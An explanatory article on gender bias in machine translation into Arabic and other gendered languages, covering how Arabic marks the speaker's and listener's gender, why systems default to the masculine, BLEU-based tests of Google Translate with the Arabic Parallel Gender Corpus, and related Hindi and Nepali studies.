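# Gender bias in machine translation into Arabic and other gendered languages, and rewriting the output to fit the speaker and listener

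## Why a translator into Arabic has to choose a gender

Machine translation is difficult when the target language requires information that the source language leaves out, and gender is a common example. The English sentence "I am a doctor and you are a nurse" can refer to two men, two women, or a man and a woman in either role. Arabic has masculine and feminine forms of both "doctor" and "nurse", so the translator has to choose one for each person. *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2021) reports that programs often produce أنا طبيب وأنت ممرضة (*ana tabib wa-anti mumarrida*), which means "I am a [male] doctor and you are a [female] nurse". If a woman doctor is speaking to a male nurse, both genders are wrong.

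Human translators face the same difficulty. Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*, so translators into five gendered languages had to make the cook a man or a woman (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021, in their survey *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*). A human translator can at least ask the author, but a program that receives one sentence at a time cannot, and it usually uses the masculine form.

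Grammatical gender is a class, such as masculine or feminine, that a language marks on nouns and on the words that agree with them, which change form to match. For objects the class is mostly arbitrary. The moon is masculine in German, feminine in French and neuter in Greek. For people it normally follows the person's gender. Savoldi and colleagues sort languages into three groups by how they mark the gender of people. Finnish and Turkish have almost no gender marking beyond pairs like "brother" and "sister". English and Danish also have gendered pronouns. Arabic, Spanish, Hindi and Italian mark gender on words across the sentence. A Turkish speaker uses the same four words for "he is a good friend" and "she is a good friend", while in Spanish the article, the adjective and the noun all change, from *un buen amigo* to *una buena amiga*.

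An English sentence about a third person often contains "he" or "she", which shows the translator that person's gender. "I" and "you" don't show gender, and neither do "doctor", "tired" or "went". Translators therefore lack this information most often in conversation, where people talk about themselves and each other. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is probably why so much of the earliest work on the subject dealt with spoken language.

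### How Arabic marks gender

Arabic has two genders and three numbers: singular, dual (exactly two) and plural. Nouns, adjectives and verbs inflect for both, so the word for nurse has six basic forms: *mumarrid* for one man and *mumarrida* for one woman, *mumarridan* and *mumarridatan* for two, and *mumarridun* and *mumarridat* for three or more. Verbs and adjectives also have to agree with the noun. *ArabiGEE* (2026), a taxonomy of Arabic grammatical errors and their explanations, gives the example *yadhhab al-mu'allima ila al-madrasa*, "the teacher goes to school". The teacher is a woman, so the masculine verb *yadhhab* should be *tadhhab*. A program that changed only the noun's gender would produce the same kind of error.

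A word can change gender in several ways, and Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022), in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, give examples of each.

| What changes | Masculine | Feminine | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | أمير *amir* | أميرة *amira* | prince, princess |
| Pattern (the vowels and consonants inside the word) | أحمر *ahmar* | حمراء *hamra* | red |
| Whole word | أبي *abi* | أمي *ummi* | my dad, my mum |
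| Enclitic | أميركم *amirukum* | أميركن *amirukunna* | your prince, said to several men or to several women |

An enclitic is a pronoun attached to the end of a word, and its gender is independent of that word's gender. In *amirukum* ("your prince"), the prince is masculine, and the ending *-kum* marks the listeners as masculine too. When speaking to a group of women about their princess, both parts change, giving *amiratukunna* ("your princess"). *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) lists separate masculine and feminine enclitics for "you" in the singular and the plural, but does not distinguish gender for "me", "my", "us" and "our". So an enclitic can mark the listener's gender, but never the speaker's.

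An Arabic word's ending does not reliably show its gender. *Khalifa* ("caliph") and *'abaqira* ("geniuses") are masculine nouns with a feminine suffix. Non-human plurals take feminine singular agreement, so the verb in *saqatat al-ashjar* ("the trees fell") is feminine even though it doesn't refer to a person. A program that simply swapped feminine-looking endings for masculine ones would introduce many errors.

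Arabic spelling also omits some gender distinctions that are heard in speech. Writers normally leave out short vowels, and in some words a short vowel is the only difference between the masculine and the feminine. ما اسمك؟, "what's your name?", is pronounced *ma ismuka* to a man and *ma ismuki* to a woman but is written the same way. The same is true of "you played" (*la'ibta*, *la'ibti*) and the "you" in the doctor-and-nurse sentence (*anta*, *anti*). Alhafni and colleagues point out that this can be convenient, since one written sentence works for both readers. But a program that reads its translation aloud still has to choose which vowel to pronounce.

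Researchers on Arabic label gender with a compact notation in which 1 stands for the speaker, 2 for the listener, M for masculine and F for feminine, while B marks a word or sentence that does not change with gender. In the Arabic for "Baby, I'm so scared right now", the word for "scared" is 1M (*kha'if*) or 1F (*kha'ifa*), the word for "baby" is 2M (*'azizi*) or 2F (*'azizati*), and everything else is B. The two choices are independent, so the sentence has four versions: 1M/2M, 1F/2M, 1M/2F and 1F/2F. "I want to thank you" has only one written version, because the listener's gender would show only in a vowel that is not written. In their 2022 paper, Alhafni and colleagues label the base and the enclitic of a word separately. "I will tell you", said to several women, contains a word labelled B+2F, because the verb stays the same whoever speaks and the attached "you" is feminine.

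### Where the masculine default comes from

Masculine default is a translation system's tendency to use masculine forms when the source does not state a gender. It arises largely because the system learns from a large body of existing translations in which masculine forms are more common, and it translates an ambiguous word with the form those texts make most probable. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (Vanmassenhove, 2024) cites the proceedings of the European Parliament, a popular training set in which male speakers outnumber female speakers two to one.

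Film subtitles lean the same way. In the Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus, a set of subtitle sentences that linguists labelled for gender, Alhafni and colleagues count 17,374 sentences that mark only the listener's gender. The listener is masculine in 12,164 of them (70%) and feminine in 5,210. (Sentences that mark only the speaker's gender are far rarer, at 1,940 masculine and 1,123 feminine.) If a program has only the 70% proportion to go on and picks the likelier gender for each listener-only sentence, it will choose masculine every time. Its output will be 100% masculine even though it learned the proportion correctly.

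The program could instead choose at random, using the masculine 70% of the time. The overall proportions would then look right, but the program would match the actual listener only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if it always used the masculine. So a developer who tunes for accuracy will end up with a program that always uses the masculine, and all its errors will be in sentences addressed to women. Real systems do better than this toy one because a word like "mum" changes the odds for the sentence it appears in.

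Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured the same effect in working systems. Translation programs commonly search for the most probable output, but they can instead sample, drawing each word at random according to its probability. In translation from German into English, the searching system produced "she" in 4% of the places where the human translation had it, and the sampling system in 35%. The comparison is a little unfair to search, because Roberts and colleagues cut that model's training short to match the two systems' overall quality, and a barely trained model may well rely more on common words. Their results in the other direction are more convincing. The German word *sie* means "she" but also "they" and "you", so it is more frequent than *er*, "he", and when fully trained models translated into German, search increased the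 share of *sie*. Search favours whichever form is more common, which in most texts is the masculine.

Rare forms can disappear from a model's translations altogether. Vanmassenhove describes a 2021 experiment in which she and her colleagues trained models on a set of translations and then had the models translate the same texts. The masculine singular *président*, already the most common French form of the word, became even more common. The feminine plural *présidentes* became rarer, and some models stopped producing it.

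Part of the imbalance in the texts comes from grammar. Arabic and Hebrew use the masculine for a mixed group or for a person whose gender is unknown, and so do French, Spanish and many other languages, as *Perceptual effects of Arabic grammatical gender on occupational expectations* notes. Linguists call this the masculine generic. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, give the French example *un athlète doit s'entraîner régulièrement*, "an athlete needs to train regularly", where the masculine noun stands for any athlete. The word is the same whether it refers to a man or to anybody, so generic uses add to the count of masculine forms in a model's training data. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), a study of translation from and into Basque, attributes the masculine default both to the higher frequency of masculine forms and to their being grammatically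 unmarked, which means that a language uses them by default.

If the masculine is the accepted form for an unknown person, a program that uses it for the athlete is following the rules of the target language. That reasoning is weaker for "I am a doctor", where the speaker is a particular person whose gender is definite but missing from the program's input. Readers also do not seem to take masculine generics as neutral. Doyen and Todirascu cite a 2008 experiment by Gygax and colleagues in which English readers followed the stereotype of an occupation (beauticians were women, politicians men), while French and German readers, who saw masculine plurals, leaned towards men even for the beauticians. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, a study of Polish, lists many experiments that found such an effect and two that did not.

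If frequency were the only influence, the nurse would have been a man, but models also learn stereotypes about occupations from the words that occur together in their training texts. Even the single word "nurse" comes back in Arabic as the feminine *mumarrida*, according to *A Gendered Approach to AI Translational Datasets*. Adjectives show the same pattern. Vanmassenhove gives two translations into French, in which "you are beautiful" became the feminine *tu es belle* and "you are smart" the masculine *tu es intelligent*. She also reports a study by Prates and colleagues, who used Google Translate to translate sentences about jobs into English from 12 languages with gender-neutral pronouns. The English output used female pronouns less often than American employment statistics would predict, so the labour market alone doesn't explain the result. Savoldi and colleagues warn that a rise in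 feminine forms may reflect stereotypically female occupations like hairdresser, so it isn't necessarily an improvement.

Balancing the training texts should help with both frequency and stereotype, but it would not reveal the doctor's gender. With perfectly balanced texts, a program that returns one translation still has to choose a gender, and if half its users are women, it will misgender about half its users whichever it chooses. Alhafni and colleagues treat this as a separate cause of bias, because even a well-balanced system can be biased if it gives a single output and has no information about the user. Vanmassenhove likewise argues that balanced data will not enable a system to offer several correct versions. This looks like the hardest cause to remove, because the English doesn't give the person's gender. Either somebody has to supply it or the system has to show more than one translation.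 Savoldi and colleagues' 2025 review of 133 papers found broad agreement that the large language models that now do much of the world's translating still default to the masculine.

### Gender left open and gender stated

If the English is only "I am a doctor", the masculine *tabib* and the feminine *tabiba* are both possible translations, and nobody can tell from the sentence alone that either is wrong. Researchers can measure how uneven the choices are over many such sentences. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, compares how often an ambiguous English word is translated as masculine with how often it is translated as feminine.

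But when the source states the gender, anyone can check the translation against it. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the word "her" refers to the doctor, so a masculine doctor in the translation is an error. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built the first test set of such sentences and ran six systems on it, four of them commercial, with Arabic among the eight target languages. The systems were prone to gender errors in every language. They made a baker masculine, for instance, when the English pronoun was "she", but changing "baker" to "pretty baker" made the translations feminine more often. "She" already settles the gender, so the systems were evidently associating "pretty" with women instead of following the pronoun. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) found that later systems still often failed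 to produce a feminine form for "she" when the profession was one that people associate with men.

A system that processes the sentence correctly will get the gender right when the source states it, but a gender the source leaves open has to be supplied separately. The gender may also be stated a few lines earlier, where a system that translates each sentence in isolation can't use it. Of the 133 papers that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, 118 worked on single sentences.

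### Correcting a translation and scoring the result

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation, and often a person does it. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had people correct translations into a feminine and a masculine version. A program can also post-edit. In the 2022 paper, Alhafni and colleagues gave their program the Arabic output of a commercial translation system and a target gender, meaning the speaker and listener gender that the output should have. The program's task, which they call gender rewriting, is to change the gendered words of a finished sentence to fit the target and leave the rest unchanged.

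The usual score for a translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in a reference translation, normally one written by a person, and penalizes output that is too short. For example, "I'm so happy for you" is *ana sa'ida min ajlik* when a woman is speaking. A program that writes the masculine *sa'id* gets three of the four words right, one of the three pairs, and none of the longer runs.

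One wrong ending therefore lowers the BLEU score a lot, but any other wrong word in that place would lower it just as much. For this reason, Savoldi and colleagues argue that BLEU is too coarse to measure gender bias. They add that a test set with the same imbalance as the training texts can give biased output a higher score, much as the accuracy count did for the program that always wrote the masculine. BLEU has probably also helped to keep the default in place. Roberts and colleagues found that searching for the most probable output scored 14 points higher than sampling, and few developers would accept a drop that large to improve some pronouns. To learn anything about gender from BLEU, a tester has to compare scores against references for the same sentence in more than one gender.

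Rewriting needs other measures, because most of the text should stay as it is. Even in the gender-balanced version of the Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus, about nine words in ten are B. Precision is the share of a program's changes that are correct. Recall is the share of the necessary changes that the program makes. Suppose 100 words in a text need changing, and a program changes 90 words, 81 of them correctly. Its precision is 81 out of 90, or 90%, and its recall is 81 out of 100, or 81%.

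F0.5 combines the two figures and gives precision (P) more weight than recall (R):

F0.5 = (1.25 × P × R) / (0.25 × P + R)

This program scores 88.0 out of 100. If its precision were 81% and its recall 90%, instead of the reverse, it would score 82.7. The extra weight on precision makes sense for rewriting, because a missed word leaves the user with the translation system's original form, while a wrong change can spoil a word that was fine.

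## Google Translate into Arabic, tested against four versions of each sentence

Ordinary collections of translations contain each sentence in only one gender, so testers can't use BLEU on them to find gender bias. The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus contains up to four versions of each sentence, and its makers used it to test Google Translate in September 2021.

### Building the corpus

Habash, Bouamor and Chung, in *Automatic Gender Identification and Reinflection in Arabic*, built the first version in 2019, which covered only the speaker's gender. They selected 12,000 subtitle sentences whose English version contained a word like "I" or "my" but not "you". Four native Arabic speakers labelled and rewrote them. On 60 sentences that all four labelled, pairs of annotators agreed 97.2% of the time. One disagreement was over "I wake up late", because the Arabic word for "late" can be an adverb,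 which never changes, or an adjective, which changes with the speaker's gender.

Only about 9% of the sentences marked the speaker's gender. In Arabic, men and women use the same word for "I" and the same first-person verbs, such as *katabtu* ("I wrote"). In a sample of 50 sentences that marked the speaker's gender, 48 were simple statements like "I am happy" or "I was happy", where an adjective or noun shows the gender.

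Version 2.0 added the listener's gender. Alhafni and colleagues started from OpenSubtitles, a public collection of 29.8 million pairs of English and Arabic subtitle lines. They searched the English side for first- and second-person pronouns, since Arabic often omits them, and found these pronouns in 13.4 million pairs. They drew 52,000 of these pairs, keeping the original proportions: 42.5% had only a first-person pronoun, 36.4% only a second-person one, and 21.1% both. They also put the 11,240 usable sentences from the first version through the new procedure, for a total of 63,240.

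Professional linguists gave each Arabic sentence two labels, one for the speaker and one for the listener. Each label was M, F or B, or N if the sentence did not mention that person. They then rewrote every sentence that had an M or an F. They could replace words but not add or remove any. "I'm sorry, you're going to have to leave" is *asif, yajib an tarhal* when a man is speaking to a man. The linguists wrote three more versions, changing *asif* to *asifa* for a woman speaker, *tarhal* to *tarhali* for a woman listener, and both words for a woman speaking to a woman.

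Because all versions of a sentence have the same number of words in the same order, a program could label the words by comparing the versions. It labeled a word B if it was identical in every version, and gave every other word the label of its sentence. About 97% of the new gendered words were another form of the original word. The rest were different words, such as "sister" for "brother".

The linguists were not allowed to guess anyone's gender from a name or a relationship. In "you are my husband" they labelled the listener masculine but left the speaker as B, because a man can have a husband too. "Hello, I'm Mary" is also B. "Hello, I'm Mary, your new neighbour" is feminine only because the Arabic word used for "neighbour" is feminine, and its masculine version keeps the name Mary. The linguists ignored third persons, so "this is the brave man" has no gender label. For sentences like "I'm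 pregnant" they could write "HARD" instead of a new version.

Alhafni and colleagues discarded 5,205 sentences because of garbled Arabic or labelling errors, which left 58,035. Almost two thirds of these (36,980) have no word that changes with the speaker's or listener's gender. Another 17,374 mark only the listener's gender, 3,063 only the speaker's, and 618 both. To balance the corpus, they added the rewritten sentences as if they were originals. Each sentence that marks one person's gender has one rewritten version, and each that marks both has three, so this added 17,374 + 3,063 + (3 × 618) = 22,291 sentences, for a total of 80,326.

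The balanced corpus comes with four sets of references, one for each combination of speaker and listener gender: 1M/2M, 1F/2M, 1M/2F and 1F/2F. It is divided into 57,603 sentences for training, 6,647 for development and 16,076 for testing. All versions of a sentence are in the same part, so nobody can train a program on one version and test it on another. Version 2.1 has the same sentences with the separate enclitic labels from Alhafni and colleagues' 2022 paper.

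### The September 2021 test

On 15 September 2021, Alhafni and colleagues ran the English side of the balanced corpus through Google Translate and scored the Arabic output against each of the four reference sets. Before scoring, they merged some Arabic spellings that writers often confuse, so that writing the letter *alif* differently would not count as an error. They also calculated a fifth score that credits a match with any of the four versions.

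| Sentences | Number | 1M/2M | 1F/2M | 1M/2F | 1F/2F | Any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80,326 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| No gendered words | 36,980 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Any gendered words | 43,346 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 13.4 |
| Only the listener marked | 34,748 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 13.3 |
| Only the speaker marked | 6,126 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
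| Both marked | 2,472 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 13.5 |

Over all sentences, the output scored 13.5 against the references for two men and 11.0 against those for two women. Sentences with no gendered words narrow the gap because they score 14.0 against all four versions. Without them, the scores are 13.1 and 8.6. For sentences that mark the gender of both people, the scores are 12.9 and 6.7.

The overall gap therefore depends on the share of sentences that contain gendered words. Balancing the corpus raised that share from 36% to 54%, so a test on the original subtitles would have given a smaller gap for the same translations. This makes the lower rows a better guide than the overall gap.

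In the first row, changing only the speaker to a woman lowers Google Translate's score by 0.4 points, while changing only the listener lowers it by 2.1. Most of that difference arises because few sentences mark the speaker's gender. The gap is 3.3 points where only the speaker's gender is marked and 4.5 where only the listener's is. Sentences that mark the listener's gender also give slightly more chances for error, with about 1.3 gendered words each, compared with 1.1 for the speaker.

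### When the English gives the gender away

Some of the English lines state a gender. The corpus pairs "I'm right here, dad" with one Arabic version addressed to dad and another addressed to mum, so Google Translate loses points against the feminine version for correctly translating "dad". If the subtitles had many more dads than mums, this could produce a gap in scores without any bias in the system.

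To check this, Alhafni and colleagues labelled the English nouns in the 43,346 sentences that have gendered Arabic words. Of 4,138 different nouns, they judged 60 to be masculine (like "policeman"), 46 feminine (like "waitress") and the rest open to either. They then sorted the sentences by the nouns they contained. The first group below includes sentences with both masculine and feminine nouns as well as sentences with neither.

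| Nouns in the English | Number | 1M/2M | 1F/2M | 1M/2F | 1F/2F | Any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gendered nouns, or both kinds | 39,484 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| Masculine | 2,606 | 14.1 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| Feminine | 1,256 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 13.2 |

In the first group, which makes up 91% of the sentences, the gap between two men and two women is 4.6 points. That is about the same as for all gendered sentences, so mentions of dads don't explain the result.

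The last row looks worse for Google Translate, because even when the English had a feminine noun, the output scored slightly higher against the references for two men (10.8) than against those for two women (10.4). But Alhafni and colleagues call their method rough, because they did not check whom the noun referred to. "My mother wants to see you" would count as feminine, although it doesn't give the speaker's or listener's gender. A masculine "you" in the Arabic would then be an ordinary masculine default and would not contradict the English.

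The final column suggests that the system made some use of feminine nouns. In the first group, giving credit for any version adds only 0.2 points to the score for two men, so very few translations can have matched a feminine version better. In the feminine group, it adds 2.4 points. Some of those translations may still have been inconsistent. If the output had the right word for "mum" but addressed her with a masculine verb, it would match part of one reference and part of another, and BLEU would not show the inconsistency.

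### What a gap in BLEU can show

A gap of 4.5 points does not mean that 4.5% of women get the wrong gender, and a small gap can go with a very uneven output. Habash and colleagues had tested Google Translate in April 2019 on the first version of the corpus. It scored 11.91 against the masculine references and 11.18 against the feminine, a gap of only 0.7. Yet when they ran a program over the Arabic output to identify the speaker's gender, it found ten masculine sentences for every feminine one. The gap was small because only 16% of the test sentences marked the speaker's gender at all. (The program was far from perfect. On sentences written by people, it missed 38% of the masculine ones and 28% of the feminine.)

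The 2021 scores allow a rough estimate of the same ratio. For sentences that mark only the listener, the "any version" score is 13.3. The score is 0.2 lower against masculine references, because some translations were feminine, and 4.7 lower against feminine references, because some were masculine. If BLEU were a simple average over sentences, which is only roughly true, masculine translations would outnumber feminine ones by more than twenty to one. Rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere from about fifteen to nearly fifty to one. For the speaker, the same calculation gives about six to one.

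The ratios in the original subtitles were only 2.3 to 1 and 1.7 to 1, so Google Translate's output seems to have been much more masculine than the human translations of the same lines.

Two other factors could explain the gap, but neither seems large enough to account for it. One is the quality of the references. Because most of the original subtitles were masculine, the linguists had to write 70% of the feminine references for the listener but only 30% of the masculine ones, so any clumsy rewriting would lower the feminine scores more. But the linguists changed only the gendered words. When Alhafni and colleagues later used a program to correct those words in Google's output, the gap on the test sentences shrank from 2.6 points to 0.5.

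The other is the masculine generic, which is a reasonable choice when the English says "you" to a group of unknown people. The original subtitles have 2,521 masculine words for two or more listeners and 88 feminine ones. But only about a tenth of the sentences that mark just the listener address more than one person, so most of the gap must come from sentences addressed to one person.

The scores are low in every column, and gender is not the main reason, since sentences with no gendered words reach only 14.0. Habash and colleagues attributed the low scores in their own test to the many errors unrelated to gender and to having only one human translation for comparison. The second problem also applies in 2021, because the four references are one translation with different word endings. Subtitle lines are also short, at about seven words, so a single different word lowers the score a lot.

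A good translation into Arabic can still get a low BLEU score. In *Large Language Models or AI Agents for English to Arabic Translation?*, Iguenfer and Chtouki (2026) had GPT-5-mini translate Wikipedia passages. On 38 passages, its BLEU score was 18.8, but two native speakers rated the same translations at about 4.5 out of 5. On another 38, the model also criticized and revised its own translations. BLEU rose from 17.7 to 22.8, but COMET, which is designed to measure whether meaning is preserved, barely changed.

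So wording alone can change a BLEU score by five points, and we couldn't infer anything about gender from a gap of that size between two different translations. The 2021 test avoids this problem by comparing one translation with references that differ only in their gendered words. The difference between 13.5 and 11.0 therefore comes from those words, though 13.5 by itself isn't a grade for Google Translate.

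The test covers only one system on one day. Film dialogue is full of commands and direct address, so the listener's gender comes up far more often than in a news article. The test also can't measure how many users were misgendered, because that depends on who uses the system and what they translate.

### Newer tests

These results describe Google Translate as it was in 2021, when it offered masculine and feminine alternatives for some language pairs but not for Arabic. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the four-version test on a newer version of the system.

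The closest newer measurement is *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025), which translated 288 sentences from the test set of Stanovsky and colleagues into German and ran the German versions through six systems. Half of the sentences are about a woman and half about a man. German job titles show gender, so the German version of "the manager fired the cleaner because she was mad" makes the manager explicitly female, and the translation should keep her female.

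| System, German to Arabic | Correct gender | Advantage for men (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 55.2% | 18.3 |
| Microsoft Translator | 54.0% | 20.8 |
| Amazon Translate | 59.2% | 15.3 |
| SYSTRAN | 51.5% | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% | 0.5 |

F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight, and the last column gives the score for men minus the score for women. Google Translate was about as accurate as the other conventional systems and much less accurate than GPT-4o-mini, a language model. Google Translate was 9 points more accurate when the person's gender matched the stereotype for the job.

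Google Translate's 55.2% is probably too low. Kappl used a program to find the matching Arabic word and check it for *ta marbuta*, the usual feminine ending, and counted the translation as wrong when the program could not determine the gender. But GPT-4o-mini scored 83.3% under the same procedure, so the procedure is unlikely to account for most of Google Translate's errors. The result also measures something different from the 2021 test, because the German sentences specify the gender and most of the English subtitles did not.

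For sentences that leave gender open, a more recent but less specific result comes from Oprea (2025). *GENDER RESOLUTION IN GOOGLE TRANSLATE AND CHATGPT* tested 175 constructed sentences in five target languages and found that both systems still tended towards the masculine. ChatGPT offered alternatives more often, but its main translations followed much the same pattern as Google's. Oprea presents the results as describing only those sentences, and they don't provide a current figure for Arabic.

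A new test could use *Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 107,000 turns of conversation in English and the Arabic dialects of 13 countries, each labelled with the gender of the speaker and the listener. Each turn has only one Arabic version, so somebody would have to write the others before repeating the 2021 comparison. El Mekki and colleagues tested 24 language models on the collection, but not Google Translate. Native speakers checked the output of six of the models and typically found the gender correct in more than 90% of cases. The prompts for these models stated the gender of both people, which Google Translate was not given in 2021.

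## Gender stated in the source and lost in translation between Hindi and English

Most of the English sentences in the Arabic test didn't specify gender, so Google Translate had to pick one. Translating from a gendered language should be easier, because the source often states the gender. Hindi marks the speaker's gender even in some verb forms where Arabic does not. For "I know", a man says *main jaanta hoon* and a woman says *main jaanti hoon*.

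Hindi pronouns, however, show gender less often than English ones. *Vah* means both "he" and "she", and *use* means both "him" and "her", so a translator into English has to find the person's gender in a nearby verb, adjective or possessive. A possessive agrees with the person or thing possessed, so "my friend" is *mera dost* for a male friend and *meri dost* for a female one, whatever the speaker's gender.

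### Four combinations of speaker and friend

Singh (2023), in *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted*, used these endings to test four translation systems. Every sentence follows one template, given here for a woman talking about a female friend:

*Main use kaafi samay se jaanti hoon, meri dost [occupation] ka kaam karti hai.*

"I have known her for a long time, my friend works as a [occupation]."

*Jaanti* shows that the speaker is a woman, and *meri* and *karti* show that the friend is too. The masculine forms are *jaanta*, *mera* and *karta*. *Use*, near the start, has to be translated as "him" or "her", but the next gendered word, *jaanti*, describes the speaker. To get the pronoun right, a system has to use the endings in the second clause.

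Singh put 1,071 occupations into each of the four combinations of the speaker's and friend's genders. Singh tested IndicTrans, an open-source academic system for Indian languages, and the commercial services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. English doesn't show the speaker's gender, so Singh could score only the friend's. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the friend's gender was correct.

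| Speaker and friend | IndicTrans | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, female friend | 1.59 | 98.32 | 1.03 | 4.39 |
| Woman, male friend | 99.25 | 90.66 | 99.72 | 95.70 |
| Man, female friend | 0.65 | 97.57 | 33.99 | 2.71 |
| Man, male friend | 99.91 | 96.45 | 98.60 | 97.48 |

(Amazon's masculine and feminine percentages for a man with a female friend add up to 102, so one of them must be a misprint.)

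Half the friends are men, so a system that always wrote "him" would score 50%. Averaged over the four rows, IndicTrans and Amazon score almost exactly 50%, Microsoft 58% and Google 96%. Google's few errors partly follow the speaker's gender. It translated a male friend as female in 9.3% of sentences when the speaker was a woman and 3.6% when the speaker was a man. Microsoft did better on female friends when the speaker was a man, which is harder to explain.

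Earlier tests of Hindi used only sentences that leave gender open, and on those IndicTrans looked like the best of the four. The usual score for such tests is the translation gender bias index, √(m × f + n), where m, f and n are the shares of masculine, feminine and neutral translations. It is 0 if every translation has the same gender, 0.5 for an even split and 1 if every translation is neutral. IndicTrans averaged 0.742 over seven sets of sentences, and Google 0.687. No mixture of "he" and "she" can score above 0.5, so IndicTrans must have used neutral wording in about half the sentences or more. That is reasonable when the Hindi gives no gender, but it doesn't show whether the system can use a gender that the Hindi does give. (A shorter paper, *Don't Overlook the Grammatical Gender* (2023), covers the same work.)

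Singh's second test set, WinoMT-Hindi, has 704 longer sentences, each about two people. A word ending shows the gender of one of them, and a later pronoun refers to that person without showing gender. In the Hindi for "the secretary asks the mover what he should do to help", the masculine verb *poochhta* ("asks") shows that the secretary is a man, and the pronoun for "he" is *vah*. A system has to connect *vah* with the secretary before it can choose "he".

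| System | Correct gender | Advantage for men (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 69.0% | 10.6 |
| Microsoft | 57.7% | 32.9 |
| Amazon | 49.9% | 51.9 |
| IndicTrans | 48.9% | 48.5 |

Google translated the secretary's question as "what to do to help", with no pronoun. Singh counted neutral translations like this as errors, although they misgender nobody. They made up only 3% to 6% of the output. Occupational stereotypes made little difference to accuracy. A system that writes "he" for nearly everyone will do so for both nurses and engineers. Singh also warns that the stereotypes came from American labour statistics and may not fit India.

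### Newer scores, mostly from Nepali

These scores are for 2023 systems, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones on the same Hindi sentences. The closest test is in Nepali, a related language. Khadka and Bhattarai (2025), in *Gender Bias in Nepali-English Machine Translation*, rebuilt both test sets and used them to test Google Translate, IndicTrans2 (the successor to IndicTrans) and GPT-4o.

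Nepali verbs also change with politeness. Khadka and Bhattarai tested a familiar and an informal level, and left out the most formal level because its verbs are the same for men and women. The table again gives the percentage of friends with the correct gender, first for the familiar level and then for the informal one.

| Speaker and friend | Google | IndicTrans2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, female friend | 100.0 / 11.6 | 99.9 / 0.2 | 100.0 / 99.9 |
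| Woman, male friend | 78.0 / 97.8 | 97.5 / 99.8 | 3.4 / 26.6 |
| Man, female friend | 99.9 / 12.6 | 99.9 / 0.2 | 99.9 / 99.6 |
| Man, male friend | 89.7 / 98.5 | 98.5 / 99.8 | 89.5 / 97.7 |

IndicTrans2 was almost perfect at the familiar level, so it can use the endings, but at the informal level it made nearly every friend male. When a woman was speaking, GPT-4o made her male friend female in 96% of the familiar sentences and 72% of the informal ones, apparently because it took the friend's gender from the verb that describes the speaker. A test with only female friends would have missed this error.

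GPT-4o chose the correct gender in 48% of the two-person sentences at the familiar level, compared with 61% for Google. Another 23% of GPT-4o's translations were neutral, often because it wrote "they" or repeated the noun. If neutral translations count as correct, GPT-4o scores 71% and Google 65%.

Scores are much higher when the text mentions only one person. Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues (2024), in *MiTTenS*, tested seven models on passages with a single gendered person, from a collection covering 26 languages. Overall accuracy into English ranged from 92.7% to 99.1%, though all seven did worse on "she" than on "he". One version of Google's PaLM 2 scored 98.4%, but only 71.4% on its worst combination of language, gender and type of passage. The model's weakest language was Hindi.

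### From English into Hindi

A translation into Hindi can lose a person's gender even when every word is correct. In the English sentence "She completed the project", the pronoun shows that a woman did it. A natural Hindi translation, *usne project poora kiya*, could refer to a man or a woman.

The cause is a rule called ergative alignment. When an action with an object is complete, Hindi normally adds *ne* to the subject, and the verb agrees with the object instead. *Kiya* ("did") is masculine here because *project* is a masculine noun. With *pariyojana*, a feminine word for "project", the verb would be the feminine *ki*, even if a man had done the work. Respectful forms can also leave gender unclear because they use a plural that can refer to one man or one woman.

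Savi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation*, tested whether a Hindi reader could still tell the gender. They ran 37,345 English sentences through five systems, and 63% to 76% of each system's translations contained *ne*. They then focused on 15,750 sentences in which the English clearly states a gender. GPT-4o-mini preserved it in only 11.1% of these, and Sarvam, an Indian translation system, in 16.0%. Telling Sarvam to preserve gender lowered its score to 14.6%.

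So Savi and colleagues tried choosing among several translations. GPT-4o-mini wrote five Hindi candidates for each sentence, and a program picked the one with the highest score. They call the first version of this program the Source-Aware Reranker (SAR), and its formula is:

score = 0.35 × quality + 1.0 × gender − 0.35 × erasure

The quality score is a rough check for odd length, repetition and leftover Latin letters. The gender score rewards a candidate that shows the gender stated in the English, and the erasure score penalizes constructions that hide it. For "She started working as a social worker in 2020", the original translation used *usne* and hid the gender. SAR chose a candidate that began with *vah* and ended in the feminine verb *hui*. It can only do this when at least one of the five candidates shows the gender, and most candidates did not. The share of GPT-4o-mini's translations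 with *ne* fell only from 87% to 76%.

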